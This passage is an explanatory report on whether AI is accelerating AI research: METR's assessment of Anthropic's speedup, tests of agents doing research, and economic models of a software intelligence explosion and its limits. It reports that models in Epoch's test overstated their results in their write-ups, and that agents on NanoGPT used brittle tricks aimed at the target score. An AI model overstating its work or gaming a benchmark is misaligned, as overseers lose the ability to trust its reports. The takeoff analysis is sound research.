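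Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regards the 12x figure as very weak evidence. The figure came from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, which staff answered with little effort, and it describes individuals rather than the company as a whole. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce 12x to 8x, but nobody knows whether the error stays the same size when the claimed gains are so much larger.

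These surveys can have very few respondents. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it, and four thought it could. If two of those four had changed their minds, the result would have fallen from 22 to 11 percent.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, but cautioned that this overstates the productivity gain. METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that the figure still implies an uplift above 2x for individual researchers, though others at METR disagree.

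The dispute is about how far extra code can substitute for other work. If every idea needed a fixed amount of code, and coding took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that researchers now write more code for each idea. If output depends equally on code and on everything else, the square-root formula from the first example gives 2.8 times the output for eight times the code. But a commenter on Kwa's post describes a team that can now test more product ideas in code and still finds good ones about as often as before, which means most of that team's extra code has added very little.

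### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

No one can run an experiment in which half of a frontier lab works without AI for a year, so METR looked for evidence of a speedup in Anthropic's results. Its staff examined internal records at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and in November METR published the public version of its roughly 100-page report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

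Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, internal surveys and figures for spending on agents. The newsletter thezvi quotes the full list. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

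That wide range is appropriate because the result depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x under different analysis choices. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x rather than 1.9x. The 1.9x estimate may be inflated because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or the difference may arise because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

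The newest data also come from models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and METR knew them only by code names. Before METR included the latest ones, the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7x. Epoch's scores for released models give about the same ratio. The increase from 1.7x to 1.9x therefore depends on unpublished scores, but most of the acceleration also appears in public data.

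METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of today's speedup to AI, perhaps 80 percent, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025, which is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation that each company speeds up once, when it learns to do reinforcement learning at scale.

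The 80 percent is AI's share of the increase. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, the estimate implies it would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.4 times its old rate, AI multiplies the pace by about 1.3.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that leaving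 them out makes METR's work harder to check.

The investigation had other weaknesses. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

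There are still reasons to take METR's judgment seriously. A marked acceleration surprised METR, which had expected diminishing returns and dependence on compute to prevent one. thezvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected an uplift of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. People who change their minds after seeing confidential data are more persuasive than people whose views it confirmed, though METR's staff did not all agree.

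Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two and that Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low. The private version also described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one leading indicator. The errors are too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning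 threshold.

There is good evidence of some acceleration at Anthropic, but its size and AI's share of it are expert judgments. These estimates also apply to benchmark tasks with clear answers. METR warns that progress on less well-specified work may differ, that many of the benchmarks are close to saturated, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any comparison with that period. It also lists reasons the acceleration may be understated, such as signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

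### How much uplift a doubling requires

The example at the start of this section can also be used to calculate how much labour it would take to double total progress. If better methods supply half of all progress and compute growth stays the same, the methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. When labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling research output through labour alone takes nine times as much labour.

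Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, did this calculation under a range of assumptions and got a labour uplift of 4x to 9x. The current figure might be nearer 10x, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Cotra compares a 10x uplift to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. This is a larger effect than having ten times as many staff, who would get in each other's way.

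In this calculation, small differences in measured progress imply very large differences in labour uplift. With the weights used here, and if AI caused all of the acceleration, a pace of 1.3x requires a labour uplift of 2.6x, while a pace of 3x requires 25x. METR's range is therefore consistent with anything from a good coding assistant to something close to an automated laboratory.

Cotra points out that 10x is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that finishes training in September is built on research from the months before, when staff were using earlier models and reporting uplifts of 2x to 6x. If those reports were too high, as METR suspects such reports often are, then on these assumptions labour uplift alone is unlikely to explain a doubling.

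### How well agents do research alone

Results are much weaker when agents do research without human help. In METR's expenditure-horizon experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, even the best agent was more cost-effective than people only on budgets up to $3,300.

To find out how much human time the improvements took, METR interviewed two of the most successful volunteers. They estimated that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours and together made training 9.8 percent faster, or 14 hours per 1 percent. METR then had a language model estimate the hours for all recent contributions, corrected those estimates against the interviews, and arrived at its figure of 16 hours, or about $2,500, per 1 percent. One volunteer had also spent some 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR left out. Spread over that volunteer's 18 records, this would add 28 hours to each,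 roughly doubling the time.

This uncertainty greatly affects the result. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, falls from $3,300 to $120 if people need only $1,000 for a 1 percent gain, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. But the size of the agents' improvements doesn't depend on what people cost. The largest was about 1.5 percent on a budget of $10,000, which would buy a 4 percent gain from people at METR's central estimate.

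Some of the agents' spending was wasteful. METR gave each agent continuous use of 32 H100 chips, and experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR expects that a better setup would make the gains cheaper but not much larger, since the agents found a few improvements early and then slowed down.

The maintainer of the speedrun judged about 70 percent of the agents' ideas good enough to accept, but these accounted for only 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Others were brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the network when the model was about to reach the target score. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants, mostly new combinations of the same few settings. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. But GPT-5.5 also studied its own timing logs and found a real improvement in how the program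 loads data.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results show less about invention.

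In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the combination of competent engineering and unacceptable research matches what METR saw on NanoGPT.

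### Whether the speedup and the failed inventions conflict

Agents that invent nothing can still speed up a company's research a great deal if people do the inventing and it takes little of their time. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Tests of whether agents can invent remove the human guidance that Anthropic's speedup mostly depends on.

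How much this explains depends on the share of research time that agents don't speed up. If choosing directions and judging results takes 10 percent of a researcher's time, and agents make everything else ten times as fast, labour uplift is 5.3x. By the same steps as before, AI progress then runs at about 1.65 times its old rate. If the share is 30 percent, labour uplift is 2.7x and progress runs at 1.3 times the old rate. Both results fall inside METR's range, so agents could be weak at invention and still accelerate AI progress.

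A full doubling due to AI is harder to explain, because on these assumptions it needs a 9x labour uplift. No agent, however fast, can provide that if people must still do more than a ninth of the work at the old speed. If the failures on invention reflect a general weakness in research judgment, most researchers probably spend more than a ninth of their time on work that agents do badly.

The assumptions could be wrong in ways that make a doubling easier. If labour matters more than experimental compute, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the uplift needed drops from 9x to 4.8x. Agents may also save compute, for example by finding a bug before an expensive run starts or by using chips more efficiently. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better at research than those in the public tests, but the most recent ones arrived too late to have done much of the past year's work.

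Research may also need less invention than Epoch's test implies. Since early 2025, volunteers have cut NanoGPT's training time by 57 percent through many small changes, none worth more than 8 percent. An agent that finds hundreds of small gains could be more useful to a company than one that occasionally has a deep idea. But most of the gains found on NanoGPT were too specific to work on other models, and a company needs improvements that still work in its next, much larger training run.

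The evidence so far better fits an AI contribution in the lower half of METR's range. An experiment could narrow the estimate by giving people the same research problem with and without agents, which METR thinks would be very informative but hard to organise. It would have the same problem as the developer trials, because the researchers who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

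## Whether automated research would keep accelerating

When AI takes over research, progress could speed up once, as if a company had gained many more researchers, and then hold at the new pace or slow as ideas get harder to find. Or it could keep accelerating, with each improvement in AI bringing the next one sooner. Anthropic's present speedup cannot show which will happen, because both would begin with faster research.

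Many people call the second possibility recursive self-improvement, but METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) points out that writers use the term in conflicting ways. Some mean any feedback from AI into AI research, while others mean only feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth. A narrower term, "software intelligence explosion", means that AI progress keeps accelerating through better software while computing hardware and human staff stay fixed. Companies would still buy more chips, but chip factories take years to build. If AI improved a thousandfold within months, most of the improvement would therefore have to come from software.

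### The feedback loop

Most models of the loop use an equation from growth economics, the same one that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied to a compute slowdown:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software, R is research effort and δ is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and β, as before, sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

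growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

As software improves, the denominator grows, so research effort has to keep rising to hold growth steady. So far, AI companies have increased it by hiring people and buying chips. Once AI does all the research, better software can supply the extra effort, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort R is then proportional to software efficiency A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

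Forecasters call r the returns to software research and usually explain it in terms of doublings. When λ is 1, A^β is proportional to cumulative research, so doubling cumulative research multiplies software quality by 2^r. If r is above 1, quality more than doubles. The chips then run more than twice as many AI researchers, who finish the next doubling of cumulative research faster than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

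Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit within 8 months. Real software would hit physical limits long before that, and r would fall towards zero as the software approached them. Nobody knows how far below those limits the first AI that can do all AI research would be.

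Progress can be very fast even when r is below 1. Suppose full automation cuts the time software takes to double in quality to one month. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. A government watching from outside might not be able to tell these two cases apart in the first month, and even the slower one would bring large changes within a year.

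### What past research has returned

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several kinds of software, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Kind of software | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
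| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure shows how rough the method can be. To get r, it divides the 28 percent yearly efficiency gain of the typical algorithm for large datasets by the roughly 7 percent yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these figures leave out. Better prompting, fine-tuning and tools multiply the gains from better training, which might double r, and entirely new abilities might double it again. Their best guess was therefore 1 to 4. But past researchers also had a growing supply of chips for their experiments. With the supply held fixed, Eth and Davidson lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2. They judged an explosion reasonably likely but were not confident. The adjustments are guesses, and each is about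 large enough to change the forecast from a fizzle to an explosion.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, doubt the measurements behind estimates of r. Many estimates measure research effort by counting papers published in one field, but language models rely on ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from image recognition. Counting only the staff and chips of AI labs leaves out academics, whose numbers have grown more slowly. Including academics would lower the measured growth of research effort and so raise the estimate of r. Estimates also generally assume that software has improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up that improvement.

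The equation is also limited because it counts researchers but has no term for how good they are. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little impact on the world. If a smarter researcher is worth many ordinary ones, the true r could be much higher than estimated. But intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r if intelligence is what research has to improve.

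### Whether a shortage of chips would cap the speedup

AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and experiments need chips. Economists describe how two inputs combine with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, meaning that one parameter fixes how easily either input can replace the other:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute for experiments, and L is research labour, human or artificial. All three equal 1 today. The weight on compute is α, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits progress however much there is of the other.

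Take equal weights, ρ = −0.2 and a fixed stock of chips. With a thousand times the labour, L^−0.2 falls to 0.25, the average of 1 and 0.25 is about 0.63, and raising that to the power −5 gives a pace 10 times today's. With a million times the labour, the pace is 24 times today's. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and Y approaches 0.5^−5, which is 32. No number of researchers could make progress faster than that. The cap is very sensitive to ρ:

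| ρ | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2x |
| −0.4 | 6x |
| −0.2 | 32x |
| −0.15 | 102x |
| −0.1 | 1,024x |
| 0 | No limit |

Epoch AI has argued that a software explosion would be short-lived, using an estimate of about −0.4 from American manufacturing. Estimates from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

Any cap rules out endless acceleration, because ideas keep getting harder to find after the pace stops rising, but it could still allow a large burst. Suppose r is 1.4, software efficiency now doubles every six months (Eth and Davidson's estimate), and unlimited AI researchers arrive all at once. With a cap of 32x, software would go through seven doublings in about a year before the pace fell back to today's level. The first half of those doublings would take less than two months. With a cap of 6x, there would be three and a half doublings in ten months, which is only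 about twice the present rate.

#### Forethought's reply

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that figures from manufacturing are weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making workers smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee. Long-run estimates of ρ are also closer to zero, because firms find new ways over time to use whichever input is plentiful, and automated researchers might make such adjustments in days.

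Davidson also argues that the number of experiments is not fixed, because when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Algorithms have kept improving over the past decade even though the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs has fallen, because those runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips. This counts against the objection that only such experiments are useful and that their number won't rise, since the largest runs grow as fast as the software improves. Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which means that a limited supply of chips would barely slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop it after a few orders of magnitude.

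Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of an explosion, defined as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. At the tenfold annual growth that Aschenbrenner assumed, this would be five years of progress in one.

The argument about shrinking numbers of large experiments is good evidence against a strict limit, but it doesn't show that small experiments are enough, because the number of researchers and total compute both rose over the same decade. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. But few of the gains found on NanoGPT help other models, so some discoveries will need tests that use a lot of compute.

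#### Estimates from AI labs

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure substitution between labour and compute at AI labs directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how far each lab shifted from staff to chips as wages rose relative to the price of compute. The result is an elasticity, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ). A shortage of chips sets a ceiling if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1, where labour and compute are substitutes.

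With all research compute as the input, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes an explosion possible if r is above 1. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances.

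The data cannot show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the equation that produced the second estimate. The first estimate avoids this problem but still depends on the same assumption.

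In the middle case, where σ is exactly 1 and ρ is 0, the speedup has no cap. But adding labour alone is less effective than adding labour and compute together, so the condition for an explosion becomes (1−α) × r > 1. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds, so r would have to exceed 3, and all their estimates of r are lower. If the compute needed for each experiment falls as fast as software improves, however, both inputs effectively grow and the threshold drops back to 1. The size of the experiments researchers need therefore matters at least as much as the exact value of ρ.

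### Why AI must become both more capable and cheaper

The models so far treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks and holds human staff and chips fixed. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

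If AI becomes more efficient but can't do more kinds of task, people become the bottleneck. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks, and the tasks must be done in fixed proportions. Even unlimited AI labour can then only double research output, by freeing everyone to work on the other half. Tadepalli assumes that tasks can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, which raises the limit to about sixfold. The limit then rises further only when AI learns to do more of the tasks.

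If AI becomes more capable but the chips can still run only a fixed amount of AI labour, that labour becomes the bottleneck, because each newly automated task spreads it more thinly. Total research cannot exceed the work of the human staff plus the work the chips can do, so growth eventually slows as ideas get harder to find. An explosion therefore requires both capability and the amount of AI labour the chips can run to grow quickly enough, and extra progress on one cannot make up for too little on the other.

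#### The two estimated returns

Each condition requires its own version of r to be above 1. For efficiency, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli uses annual rates on a logarithmic scale of 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for staff, or about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold growth per year. This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

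Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon as a substitute, assuming that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The human completion times in METR's test set suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. Tadepalli then removes the part of horizon growth that came from extra compute (about half), allows for substitution between tasks, and gets a return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

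Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input from its range. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations, which is a firmer result.

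That result is only as reliable as the time horizon it is based on. The estimate of how work is distributed across task lengths comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Agents also fail at many tasks well within their horizons, especially those that need judgment. If the horizon for real research grew only as fast as OpenAI's 80 percent horizon appears to have grown between March and October, the capability return would be about 0.6 instead of 3.45, and capability could be the bottleneck after all.

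The efficiency return is no more secure. Tadepalli combined four measures of progress, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others:

| What became cheaper | Efficiency gain per year | Return on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2x | 1.36 |
| Training language models to a fixed performance | 2.7x | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition models to a fixed performance | 2.5x | 1.07 |
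| Training, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1x | 0.10 |

With equal weights, the combined return would be 0.92, below the threshold. The last measure is arguably more relevant than its low weight implies. It comes from a study that retrained old models with and without particular innovations and attributed most past gains to methods that help only at larger scale. If companies could no longer add chips, they might lose much of that kind of progress. However, Tadepalli measures research effort by staff at leading labs. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23 percent a year, and dividing by that figure instead would give a return above 4.

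Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't be used to answer the objection about chips, and it makes an explosion look too likely. It also leaves out AI whose research judgment far exceeds that of the best people, which would count only as a gain in efficiency. That omission may make an explosion look too unlikely. People always keep some share of the tasks in the model, so it doesn't describe fully automated research.

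### How many researchers can work at once

Even with plenty of chips and capable AI, some research has to happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from a difference between producing goods and producing ideas. A firm that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many goods by doing everything twice, but a research team that does everything twice gains no new ideas from the repetition. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results.

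The standard equation allows for some duplication through λ, but it still implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any length of time. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can build on it.

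Trammell therefore adds another quantity, parallelisation technology, which sets how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. It includes better simulators, faster chips and software that coordinates teams of agents. What happens after automation depends on how quickly it improves:

- If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds, and an explosion follows when r is above 1.
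- If it improves more slowly than that but still outpaces the growing difficulty of ideas, an explosion happens more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share code, records and context without months of onboarding. Trammell expects this to bring one large increase in how many can work together, but there would still be a limit. Copies of one model also tend to think alike. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, GPT-5.5 mostly recombined the same few settings, so a thousand copies might have repeated much of each other's work.

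Training is the clearest example of work that takes time no matter how many researchers there are. If every new generation of AI needed a two-month training run, there could be only six generations a year. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. This approach requires shorter runs to keep producing better models, which they acknowledge might not happen.

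Trammell proposes an experiment to measure how strong these limits are. Researchers would give larger and larger populations of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for the same fixed period. They could then see how many agents it takes before additional ones mostly repeat each other's work, and how far better coordination software raises that number. Fixing the period helps separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find over time. NanoGPT is a convenient test because each run is short, but for the same reason it would underestimate the waiting involved in frontier research.

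### Could decades pass before takeoff?

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forum post, argues that the limit on sequential work also applies to learning. According to the post, current models reason far faster than people but learn new skills slowly, because developers have to build training problems and then train the next model, which takes weeks or months. Automating those steps would not speed them up much, because computation takes most of the time. AI that can do all AI research might arrive between 2028 and 2032 and still be no quicker than people at inventing a better way to learn.

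By then, according to the post, growth in computing power will be slowing. The training cycle would become fast enough to guarantee a breakthrough only after robots had built enough new industry to expand the chip supply a thousandfold, around 2044 to 2050. The post offers this as an upper limit, not its main forecast. In the discussion below it, the author gives a 50 percent chance of takeoff by 2032.

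The argument shows that explosive progress could come long after automated research, even if AI can do everything a human researcher can. But a delay of decades requires a large population of AI researchers to fail, year after year, to find a faster way of learning. It also requires AI to give them little help in the meantime, although AI has already helped speed up Anthropic's research. A delay of a few years requires much weaker assumptions.

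Feedback from the rest of the economy could also shorten the gap. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes research in other sectors, which can improve chips, among other things, and the extra income that pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of other research produced a singularity, or growth without limit, within six years. Software doesn't have to sustain the acceleration alone in this result, so an r below 1 would not rule out acceleration in the economy as a whole.

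### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the larger claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but challenges the assumption that growth would then keep accelerating for long enough to reach that level. Fast growth often flattens. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to real data, predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026.

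Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and physical resources run out. The fifth is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the quantities that engineers improve. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

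Two of these reasons are already in the growth models, as β and as the limits on substitution, so what matters is their size. In Thorstad's own example, semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry had to spend far more on research to keep doubling chip capacity every two years. But that 18-fold increase in effort is about four doublings, and it produced more than 21 doublings of capacity. The equivalent of r was therefore about 5, far more than an explosion requires, even though ideas had become much harder to find.

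The point about intelligence is harder to answer. In the equations, A is the efficiency of software, and a hundredfold gain in efficiency need not make AI a hundred times better at anything. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, Davidson's 100,000-fold explosion would bring five steps. That might still be a large advance, since about four such steps separated GPT-2 from GPT-4 under Aschenbrenner's assumptions. But it would be finite, not limitless as the word "singularity" suggests. Genewein and colleagues add that AI trained mainly on human work might struggle to go beyond human concepts, which they call the abstraction barrier. But they also find it hard to believe that hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would make no real difference.

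Thorstad also examines the philosophical arguments for an explosion. David Chalmers proposed that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in intelligence over an average person let him design a computer when the average person could design nothing. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many equally intelligent people lacked Turing's gift for design. Nick Bostrom argued that intelligence grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Thorstad accepts several of Bostrom's examples of how AI could improve, such as larger datasets, but sees no reason to expect those improvements to continue for long.

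The estimates of r are better evidence than either philosopher had, because they cover years of research in several fields. But they only partly meet Thorstad's demand, because they measure past returns, and an explosion requires r to stay above 1 through many doublings beyond those in the data.

### The measurement that would help most

In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by more than a factor of ten.

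The measurement would track each month how much inference compute the best models need to do a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. Existing estimates rely mostly on training costs or the prices of open models, both poor substitutes. Leading AI companies could measure this on their own models, and METR says they could release much more data on how AI affects their research. METR considers the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop.

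Companies would also need to record how much labour and experimental compute produced each gain, since r is a ratio and the growth of research effort is also disputed. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. If teams with a tenth of the usual chips found nearly as many improvements, and those improvements also worked in the largest models, the compute objection would be much weaker. If their discoveries fell by nine tenths, adding AI researchers without more compute could do little to speed up progress. Only a few companies have enough chips to run the test at the scale of their largest models.

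## How forecasters turn the evidence into dates

To predict when AI research will be automated, a forecaster has to estimate how capable AI must become and how quickly it is improving. Forecasters can estimate the rate of improvement from trends, but they mostly have to guess the required capability, because no company has yet operated without human engineers. Different guesses can move the predicted date by decades.

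### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model is the most detailed public attempt to turn this evidence into dates. Its users supply projections of computing power and research staff, and a range for each uncertain parameter, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. The program then simulates AI progress many times, using different values from those ranges. Each run produces one set of dates, and the dates from all the runs form a probability distribution.

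Every run repeats the same loop. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks agents can do. Agents and human engineers supply coding labour, which together with computing power determines how many experiments the company can run. Research taste determines how much it learns from them. The company uses those lessons to improve its algorithms, which raises effective compute.

The simulation has three stages. In the first, agents take over coding along an S-shaped curve until they reach the Automated Coder milestone. The AI Futures Project lets this curve level off slightly above 100 percent, because a ceiling of exactly 100 percent would always leave people some important coding to do. In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until AI reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone, when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers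 without AI. The third stage continues to TED-AI and superintelligence, using feedback equations like those in the previous section.

The second stage depends on extrapolating the value of research taste beyond the human range. Lifland's median assumption is that a top researcher's taste is worth four times a typical researcher's. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, each standard deviation multiplies the value of taste by about 1.6. The taste of an AI nine standard deviations above the median would then be worth 64 times a typical researcher's. Nobody has observed taste at that level, so there are no data to show whether the pattern holds there.

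### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

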